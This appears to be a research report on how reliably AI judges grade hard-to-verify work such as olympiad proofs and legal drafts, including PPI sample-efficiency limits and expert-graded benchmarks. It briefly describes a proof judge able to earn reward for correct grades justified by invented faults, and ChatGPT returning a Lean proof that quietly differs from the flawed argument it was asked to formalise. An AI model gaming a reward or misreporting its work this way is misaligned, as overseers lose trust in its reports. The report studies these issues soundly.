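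A better formula won't remove the limit under these assumptions. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes/no grades, no unbiased method is more precise than tuned PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues later reached a matching result for large samples in a different way.

Dorner and colleagues measured this factor for real judges. On MMLU, they used each judge's own choices as the answer key, and on MT-Bench they compared GPT-4's preferences with those of human experts. The factor stayed below 2 on MT-Bench for all six models. On MMLU it exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model, and it was often well below 2 even when the judge was stronger than the model it graded. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

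High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can have zero bias and a factor of exactly 1, meaning no saving, at any level of agreement from 50% to just short of 100%. A team using such a judge wouldn't know that its bias is zero, and finding out would take as many expert grades as measuring the system's score directly.

### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

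A judge's errors can affect two systems unequally, so it can rank the worse system first. For example, a judge might grade ten questions, each with two possible answers, by answering them itself and accepting any answer that matches its own. It gets questions 1 to 7 right and the other three wrong. System A gets questions 1 to 8 right, and system B gets all ten right. The judge accepts nine of A's answers, including the two wrong ones, but only seven of B's.

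| Questions | Judge's answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Right | Right, accepted | Right, accepted |
| 8 | Wrong | Right, rejected | Right, rejected |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected |
| True score | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Judge's score | | 9 | 7 |

With only two options, A's wrong answers on questions 9 and 10 must match the judge's, so A gains two points for them. B loses a point for every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that when every question has two options, the judge completely reverses the ranking of any set of systems that are right wherever the judge is right. They also show that the sample efficiency factor for such a system can't exceed 1.125, so the judge is of little use even after correction.

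Real systems don't fit this pattern perfectly. When Llama-3-70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, their ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. Dorner and colleagues then tried an artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time but chose its wrong answers at random, and it kept the ranking almost intact. A less accurate judge can therefore rank systems better if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, which is why the shared errors that Goel and colleagues measured matter.

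High agreement with experts does not ensure that a judge ranks systems correctly. If a judge agrees with experts on 90% of each system's answers, its score for each system could still be up to 10 points too high or too low. Without further evidence, it can reliably rank only systems whose true scores differ by more than 20 points.

### Why old error rates fail on a new system

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new system saves expert grades, but it can make the corrected scores wrong. The example below uses the two TNRs that Zhou and colleagues measured for one judge, one on a weak solver and one on a strong solver. It assumes a TPR of 95% for both, and the true scores are invented.

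| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 40% | 80% |
| TPR | 95% | 95% |
| TNR | 68% | 17% |
| Share the judge accepts | 57.2% | 92.6% |
| Raw agreement | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Sample efficiency factor | 1.64 | 1.03 |

The judge adds almost nothing to the expert grades for the new system, even though its raw agreement with the experts is slightly higher than for the old one. Combining the judge with 100 expert grades is as informative as having 164 expert grades alone for the old system, but only 103 for the new one.

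Suppose the team corrects the new system's score using the old error rates:

(0.926 + 0.68 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.68 − 1) = 0.606 / 0.63 = 96%

The raw score was about 13 points too high, and the corrected score is 16 points too high. Applying PPI with the old system's gap would give 75%, which is closer to the truth only by chance.

Using the correct TNR of 17% gives a corrected score of exactly 80%, but the correction then divides by only 0.12, so an error of one point in the accepted share changes the result by eight points. If experts graded 480 of the new system's answers to measure the judge's error rates, the corrected score would have a margin of about 19 points. The average of the experts' grades on those 480 answers would have a margin of 3.6 points, which tuned PPI would reduce to 3.5.

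*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, treating Qwen as the older model with labelled answers and Gemma as a new model without any. The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in biology, with Mistral Large as the judge.

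| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, Qwen's rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its uncorrected scores already put the wrong model ahead, and correcting both models' scores with Qwen's rates more than doubled that lead, with no sign of the error in the interval. Using each model's own rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to use. Tuned PPI, with the same total number of labels as the first correction, identified the better model, but it overstated the lead and its interval did not contain the true value.

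Error rates may be similar enough across systems to reuse. Fiedler suggests checking this by comparing TPR + TNR for each system. The check would have given clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in TPR + TNR between the two models was not statistically significant. The shared correction in mathematics still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the true lead was only 0.3 points. The check also requires labelled answers from the new system, and a team that has those can use them for PPI.

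Law was difficult for a different reason. Mistral Large's TPR and TNR were similar across the two models, but it judged both poorly. It accepted 72% of Gemma's answers when only 33% were right. Tuned PPI estimated 37%, so correction can repair a very bad score if the labeled answers come from the system being graded. But the questions were multiple-choice with an answer key, so the labels were more reliable than lawyers' grades of a draft contract would be.

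### Ways round the limit

#### Dividing the questions into groups

A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects, so a team could correct its scores separately for each subject and combine the results. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports considerably better confidence intervals from this method than from ordinary PPI or human labels alone.

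Part of that gain comes from the grouping itself, which a team can use without a judge. Dorner and colleagues measured what the judge adds within each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged a stronger model, Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject. Even when the roles were swapped, it exceeded 2 in only six subjects with Claude as the judge and one with Llama. On this evidence, grouping helps but rarely gets past the limit of 2.

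#### Non-random sampling

The limit assumes that experts grade a random sample. Grading accepted and rejected answers at different rates, as in the earlier estimate of TNR, can in principle save far more expert grades. The judge in the earlier example rejects all 10 of a system's wrong answers and 10 correct ones. Everything it accepts is correct, so the team could have experts grade only the rejected answers, which would raise the factor from 1.8 to 9.

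That depends on knowing that the accepted answers are all correct, but a weaker judge fails by accepting wrong answers. In the worked example, 18% of the new system's accepted answers are wrong. The best split of expert grades between accepted and rejected answers would raise the factor only from 1.03 to 1.04.

Lee and colleagues propose a related strategy for the error-rate correction. After a pilot with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, a team calculates how many more of each it needs for the narrowest confidence interval. On a hard-to-verify task, though, the team learns whether an answer is correct only after an expert grades it, so it can't choose in advance how many wrong answers the experts will grade.

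Choosing queries carefully also helps little while the judge's bias remains. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this for finding the top items in a ranking, with a Llama model and a budget of 120 queries. Careful choice alone raised the share of top items found from 0.50 to only 0.51. Modelling the judge's bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82. These results concern rankings, so they don't contradict Dorner and colleagues' limit on estimating a score.

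Most versions of PPI assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, so a team that uses early results to decide what to grade next needs a different formula. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops one for ranking models when earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next.

#### Using only some of the judge's verdicts

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and uses the judge's verdicts only there. The paper tests this on about 55,000 comparisons between chat answers, on which GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time. Training the classifier requires human-labelled examples of agreement and disagreement, and a team with a few hundred expert grades can spare few of them for this.

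*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's TPR and its rate of wrongful acceptance into the estimate, and one version lets these rates vary between groups of answers. This could help where a judge is good at some kinds of answer and bad at others. But the method still needs information about the rates, and the worked example shows that taking it from an older system is dangerous.

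#### Asking for a degree of confidence

A judge's grades carry more information as probabilities, such as 55% for one answer and 99% for another, than if both answers are simply marked correct. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using the probability it assigned to the evaluated system's answer as the grade. This raised the factor for every system. The factor stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are slightly weaker. It rose slightly above 2 for Llama-3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

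They also prove that PPI's factor is still at most 2 for graded confidence, under a similar condition on how well the judge predicts the expert's grade. Confidence scores are worth collecting when they are available, but a weaker judge still faces this limit. Chen, Lu and colleagues add that for scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, estimating the average expert grade separately for each score can be more precise than assuming that a 4 is worth twice as much as a 2.

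#### Tasks where judging is much easier

The most promising exception is a task where the judge makes far fewer mistakes in grading than the system makes in answering. For systems that are right at least half the time, Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit of 2/ε, where ε is the judge's error rate divided by the system's. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, ε is 0.25 and the limit rises to 8.

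Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and the judge has a TPR and TNR of 95%. The factor is then 3.7, so 100 expert grades are as useful as about 370 would be without the judge. This large reduction in expert grading could be possible on tasks with a detailed rubric or a reference answer. Dorner and colleagues also mention tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Synthetic preferences are meant to supply such data.

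The advantage shrinks as the system improves, even if the judge gets no worse. When the system reaches 95%, the same judge's factor falls to 1.8. A judge therefore saves experts the most time when the system is mediocre.

### Planning and reporting a corrected score

Without a judge, a team needs 246 random expert grades to measure a true score of about 80% to within 5 points. A factor of 2 would reduce this to 123, but the judge in the worked example would reduce it only to 238. The team can't know the factor before it has some expert grades of the new system, so it is safest to plan for all 246 and treat any benefit from the judge as extra precision.

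Lee and colleagues want reports to include a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in both the large set graded by the judge and the smaller set that experts also graded. Publishing only the judge's average with an interval based on thousands of verdicts makes a biased score look exact. Fiedler's checklist also includes the name of the correction, the judge's TPR and TNR for each system with their margins of error, and whether the systems shared any expert grades. When the TPR and TNR add up to little more than 1, he advises making a weaker claim instead of switching to whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

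## Checking AI grades of mathematical proofs against mathematicians

Mathematicians' grades are a reliable standard for testing an AI judge. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that graders of competition mathematics agree about 90% of the time when they can only mark a solution right or wrong. But the best systems now write proofs that very few people can grade.

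### A right answer with a broken proof

A problem shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for every real number α such that, for each positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean "round down". The answer is the even integers, and anyone with an answer key could mark it in a second. Most of the work lies in proving that no other number will do.

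In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 attempt the proof. It wrote that any number other than an even integer is an odd integer plus a fraction of at least 2/3, and dealt only with that case. But 2.2 is an even integer plus 0.2, so the proof omits it, along with infinitely many other numbers. The answer is still right, and it correctly implies that 2.2 fails. Rounding down the first five multiples of 2.2 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, which add up to 31, and 31 isn't a multiple of 5.

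Seed-OSS-36B, an open ByteDance model acting as the judge, accepted this step. A human expert rejected it because it left out numbers equal to an even integer plus a fraction below 1/3. The judge also accepted a proof in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as the same polynomial. By that reasoning, x² and x + 2 would be the same, because both equal 4 when x is 2.

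### What expert graders look for

The experts in this study checked the calculations and the logic of every step. When a proof used a known theorem, they confirmed that the theorem's conditions held and that it implied the result the proof took from it. When a proof claimed that one case "follows similarly" from another, they worked out whether it did. When a proof omitted a case, they marked the conclusion as wrong because there was no faulty line to mark. They also rejected every step that relied on an earlier mistake, even if the step's own reasoning was sound.

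Proof graders apply different standards. Olympiad markers usually give 0 to 7 points and award partial credit from a marking scheme. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares seven AI judges with experts on university-level proofs. It uses two rubrics, one of which lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. A judge and an expert can therefore agree on the mathematics and still give different grades, so a team should give both the same rubric before counting their disagreements as errors.

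### Judging frontier models step by step

Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the IMO and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one proof per problem in numbered steps, without web search or code. After removing badly formatted attempts, the team had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. About 78% of the solutions were to open-ended problems, which a judge can't grade just by checking the final answer.

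The 52 graders, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours on the work. Grading each solution took about 90 minutes and was followed by three rounds of review. The graders had the official solutions and could use software, including language models. This is a small weakness in the design, because a grader who consults a model may miss the same errors as the model.

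The experts found 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

The team then tested 29 AI judges, six of which are shown in the table. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR). In the last column, a flawed solution counts as rejected if the judge rejected any of its steps.

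| Judge | TPR on steps | TNR on steps | Balanced accuracy on steps | Flawed solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 83.4% | 90.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8% | 15.3% | 56.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 54.3% | 16.5% |

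The weaker judges accepted most solutions, whether correct or flawed. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions and 132 of the 158 flawed ones, so about three quarters of the solutions it accepted were wrong. GPT-5 accepted 36 correct solutions and 10 flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues note that the judges' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a judge needs a minimum level of that ability.

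They also found, as Zhou and colleagues had, that stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch. All three models that wrote the solutions were better at spotting errors in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in the other two models' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest for both GPT-5 and Gemini itself to spot.

The 1,860 steps provide less evidence than 1,860 independent steps would. Every step that relies on a mistake also counts as wrong, so a judge that misses one early error will often miss five or six later wrong steps too. A judge's TNR on steps therefore depends heavily on whether it catches a much smaller number of separate mistakes.

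### Rejecting a proof for the wrong reason

A judge can reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw. Pandit and colleagues tested for this by comparing the first step each judge rejected with the first step the experts rejected. By the published rates, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but identified the experts' first error in only 107. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 143 and identified the first error in 81.

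In the remaining cases, the judge either objected to a sound step or missed the first error and caught a later one. An accept/reject test counts all of these as correct verdicts. These verdicts may be good enough for a team that only wants to filter out bad proofs, but someone repairing the proof would start in the wrong place. A judge that rejects sound steps may also do much worse on a system that makes fewer mistakes, because more of its objections will be to correct proofs.

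Specialised judges did especially badly at finding the first error. A process reward model scores each step, and developers usually train it on whether the step leads towards the right final answer. The best-known open one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier test in which about 90% of the questions have a single final answer. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify.

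These scores are balanced F1, the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR:

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 10% has a balanced accuracy of 50% but a balanced F1 of only 18, so balanced F1 heavily penalises judges that accept everything. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for guessing. That is too high here, because a solution has about nine steps and a guess would seldom pick the right one. The fall from 78.3 to 37.3 is still very large, but it could have several causes, because Hard2Verify has harder and more open-ended problems, and stronger models wrote the solutions.

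Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 on steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

### Is checking a proof easier than writing one?

Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers grade their own work. On most problems, a solver graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers conclude that a judge may not need to be as capable as the system it grades.

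However, the comparison sets a low bar. Suppose a model writes ten steps and gets six right. If it then accepts all ten as judge, it grades six correctly, which equals its score as a solver. Catching just one of the four wrong steps, without rejecting any right ones, would make checking look easier than solving. Claude Sonnet 4 could clear that bar while missing more than half of the wrong steps. Each model was also grading its own work, so the result is weak evidence of how well a weak judge grades a stronger system. The same study has better evidence on that question, since it also found that Claude Sonnet 4 was poor at finding errors in the two stronger models' proofs.

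### Other sets of expert-graded proofs

Several groups have collected expert grades of proofs since early 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade leading models' answers to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Models grading the same answers inflated some scores by up to a factor of 20. The far larger *Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs that people marked right or wrong. A model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the corpus, judged proofs about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model tested.

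IMO-GradingBench (2025), from Google DeepMind, contains 1,000 human-graded solutions. ProofGrader (2025) uses 435 solutions to 145 competition problems, graded from 0 to 7, and its best automatic grader was off by slightly less than one point on average. In FaithSieve (2026), mathematicians mark the first step that breaks a proof of an olympiad-style algebra or number theory problem. The proofs are GPT-4o's attempts at correct solutions, so the errors are natural, but they come from a much weaker system than those in use today.

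| Set | Size | What the experts recorded | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof or Bluff?* | 6 problems, several models | Points from 0 to 7 | Natural |
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | Over 5,000 proofs | Right or wrong | Natural |
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 proofs | Points from 0 to 7 | Natural |
| ProofGrader's set | 435 proofs | Points from 0 to 7 | Natural |
| Pandit and colleagues | 200 proofs | Right or wrong for each step | Natural |
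| *FaithSieve* | 350 problems | First wrong step | Natural |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 48 proofs | Points from 0 to 7 | Planted |

*The Open Proof Corpus* is the closest match for a team whose judge will only accept or reject proofs. A team that wants to know why its judge fails would learn more from grades for individual steps.

### Planted errors and training on them

Ospanov and colleagues altered the official solutions to the 2025 USAMO by hand. For each new version, they chose a target grade, then introduced faults that would lose the right number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts graded each of the resulting 48 solutions.

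The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for grades on a scale. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time.

No AI judge reached 0.70 with ordinary prompting and voting, even when given the official solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best judge scored 0.53. The gap between 0.76 and the best judges' scores is not very precise, because it comes from 48 solutions to only six problems. The drop to 0.53 matters more for hard-to-verify work, where an official solution seldom exists.

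The same study tried training judges on synthetic errors. Claude Opus 4.6 received a sound proof, a marking scheme and a target grade, and wrote a flawed proof to match that grade. It then criticised and revised the proof until the flaws fitted the grade. Experts who graded 50 of these proofs came within a point of the intended grade 83% of the time, so the labels were fairly accurate.

Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on the results. The table shows weighted kappa before and after.

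| Judge | With solution and scheme, before | After | With neither, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

When given the official solution and marking scheme, both models graded better after training, the smaller one much better. Without either document, both still graded at close to chance, perhaps because they had learned to compare a proof with its marking scheme but not to find faults unaided. The test proofs were also synthetic, so some of the improvement may come from recognising how Claude plants errors. Extended reasoning might have improved the results, but neither model used it.

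### DeepSeekMath-V2: a judge whose criticisms another model checks

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built a judge of proofs for its 2025 system DeepSeekMath-V2. People supplied the first labels. Experts graded a sample of model-written proofs as 1 if the proof was complete, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a judge that lists a proof's faults and gives it a grade. The reward for the grade was

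1 − |judge's grade − expert's grade|

Under this reward, a judge that gives a 0 to a proof that deserves a 0 earns full marks even if it invented the fault. The same loophole applies to GPT-5's rejections on Hard2Verify.

To stop the judge from inventing faults, DeepSeek added a second model that reads the proof and the judge's criticisms and scores whether the faults are real and justify the grade. Experts labelled a sample of criticisms to train this model too. DeepSeek multiplied the judge's reward by this model's score, so the judge no longer earned a high reward for a correct grade justified by an invented fault. The average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the second model assigned the quality scores, the increase is not independent evidence that the criticisms improved.

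Once both models worked well enough, DeepSeek used them to label new proofs. The judge criticised each proof many times, and the second model checked every fault it reported. A proof received a low grade if the second model confirmed enough of the criticisms, and full marks if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

Grading a proof repeatedly helps if the judge sometimes detects the fault. If it detects a missing case 20% of the time, 16 independent attempts have a 97% chance of detecting it at least once. But if the judge never detects that kind of omission, the proof gets full marks on every attempt, and the next judge is trained on that label. Human labels at the start don't prevent this, so a team that copies the method should keep sending some of the proofs with full marks to experts.

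### What a machine-checked proof settles

Graders of research proofs have no official solution to consult, as olympiad graders do, and only a handful of people may know the subject well enough to judge an attempt. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research-level problems, set by specialists, whose proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Formal proofs are one way around this shortage. A person or, often now, an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean then checks that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. If it accepts the proof with no gaps and no extra assumptions, the formal theorem is true for all practical purposes, which is far more assurance than any AI judge gives.

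People still have to check that the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A translator might formalize this as "for every number n, there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime." If the translator forgets the words "larger than n", the primes 3 and 5 are enough to prove the statement, and Lean accepts the proof. Real mistakes of this kind can be hard to spot because they are in the definitions. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula copied straight from a paper may mean something different.

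This is still much less work than reading the proof. A mathematician can compare a page or two of statement and definitions with the original and let the computer check a thousand pages of argument.

A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the theorem passed the check even though the written proof was wrong.

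Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

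Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that could certify translations of every possible text, but it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a particular translation.

The mismatch is a problem for anyone using Lean instead of experts to test a judge of written proofs. In the factorisation example, Lean's verdict would label the written proof correct, so a judge that missed the false factors would score higher than one that spotted them.

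### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI said that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

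OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

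The three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because nobody had reviewed the rest in a day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean versions. Other mathematicians gave impressions of a few papers rather than grades, and commented mainly on the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

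Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports one informal test of an AI judge, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, labeled at least one of the high-profile results a "serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The model may have found a real flaw or rejected a correct proof that it couldn't follow. Its verdict doesn't show which, so a mathematician still has to check the proof.

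An AI judge would also struggle to filter a collection like this because so many attempts at open problems fail. Suppose a system attempts 4,000 problems and solves 400. A judge with GPT-5's rates on whole solutions in Hard2Verify, which are probably optimistic for research mathematics, would accept 343 of the correct proofs and 228 of the 3,600 wrong ones, so two in five of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Even with a TNR of 99%, about one in ten would be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate how heavily the published results were filtered.

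Graders are scarcest for the biggest claims. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, but other experts can't check it until then.

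We would learn more about the 722 manuscripts from a random sample than from the reactions so far. If specialists thoroughly checked 60 randomly chosen manuscripts without Lean proofs and found no serious error, the true error rate among such manuscripts would probably be below 5%. The specialists' grades could also be used to test whether an AI judge can be trusted with the rest, but only if they found enough wrong proofs to measure the judge's TNR.

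## Checking AI grades of legal drafting against lawyers

Most studies that compare AI grades with lawyers' grades use exam answers or questions about existing contracts, and very few use drafted documents. Drafts are also harder to grade because graders lack aids such as a professor's model answer or a signed contract to check against.

### What makes a draft hard to grade

Two lawyers asked for the same clause will write different texts, and both may be good, so a draft's resemblance to one reference draft is weak evidence of its quality. A clause's quality also depends on the client and the governing law. In California, for example, a promise to indemnify someone (to cover their losses) includes a duty to defend them against claims unless the contract says otherwise. A lawyer there may need to exclude that duty, but wouldn't need to where the law doesn't imply it.

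A polished draft can also leave out something the client needs. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) argues that fluency is a poor guide to legal quality, and that drafting differs from answering legal questions because the text may become binding. It tests models on 22 types of clause, using a list of 34 kinds of legal failure. Its rubric has nine dimensions, including completeness, risk allocation and regulatory compliance.

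### An indemnity clause with a missing exception

Suppose that a software supplier wants an indemnity clause for a contract with a customer, and a model writes this:

> The Supplier shall indemnify the Customer against all losses, costs and reasonable legal fees arising from any third-party claim that the Customer's use of the Software infringes intellectual property rights. The Customer shall notify the Supplier promptly of any such claim and allow the Supplier to conduct the defence.

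The clause reads well, but it has no exception for claims caused by the customer's own changes to the software. If the customer adds a feature that infringes a patent, the supplier may have to pay. The supplier's lawyer would reject the draft, but the customer's lawyer might welcome it.

| What the AI judge receives | What it can justify |
|---|---|
| The clause alone | The clause is clear and covers infringement claims. The AI judge can't tell whether it suits the client. |
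| The clause and the client's identity | The indemnity is broad for a supplier. To reject it for the missing exception, the AI judge must already know that suppliers usually want one. |
| The same, with a checklist that includes the exception | The draft fails because a required term is missing. |
| The same, with a checklist that omits the exception | Every listed term is present. The AI judge can't tell whether the list is complete. |

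An incomplete checklist can do more harm than none, because a page of ticked items looks like proof that the clause is complete.

A developer could easily make a synthetic preference by deleting the exception from a sound clause and labeling the original as better. That label would be right only if the instruction said that the client was the supplier. Without that detail, the AI judge might learn to prefer clauses with the exception for every client, including customers, who are better off without it.

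### Checking the authorities

Checking a citation to a statute or case in a court document or legal opinion means checking that the authority exists, that it says what the text claims, and that it applies to the matter. Software can check that the authority exists by searching a database. Somebody has to read the passage to check what it says, and deciding whether it applies takes legal judgement.

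*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of a citation that passes only the first check. Two Swiss parties and a French one have a contract with a clause that sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts, and one Swiss party wants to start arbitration against the other. The exam question is whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act determines the clause's validity.

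A model answered yes and cited Article 193 of the Act. That article exists, but it covers depositing arbitration awards and certifying that they can be enforced. The professor starts from Article 176 and, following the view of Switzerland's highest court, concludes that the Act doesn't apply because both parties to the dispute are based in Switzerland.

Fan and colleagues tell their AI judge to expect precise citations of statutes, down to the paragraph or letter, and they designed the prompt to penalise invented ones. The AI judge can also compare the citations with those in the professor's answer. If an answer cites an authority that the professor didn't, the AI judge has to rely on its memory of Swiss law. A team could avoid this by giving the judge the text of every cited authority.

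It also helps to have lawyers grade citations separately. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed Greek lawyers scored five models' answers to each of 87 bar exam questions, giving separate marks from 1 to 10 for the facts, the cited articles and the analysis. A team can use separate marks to check whether its AI judge agrees with lawyers about citations, because an overall score could hide disagreement about them.

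### Exam answers

Fan and colleagues' comparison uses 50 answers from law exams at the University of Zurich. Three legal experts independently scored each answer from 0 to 10. The average correlation between their scores was 0.70, but quadratic weighted kappa was only 0.49, and two experts' scores typically differed by about two points.

The AI judge scored each answer with GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 and kept the lowest of the three scores. The team left out each of the three experts in turn and checked whether the judge or that expert came closer to the average of the other two. The judge was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert left out. It therefore passed the alternative annotator test against all three experts, with no allowance for its lower cost.

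That is a good result, but the experts' disagreement made it easier to achieve than it sounds. An AI judge that avoids extreme scores can land closer to the experts' average than an expert with firm and correct views. The AI judge also had a professor's answer for every question, whereas a client reviewing a draft contract seldom has a perfect version to compare it with.

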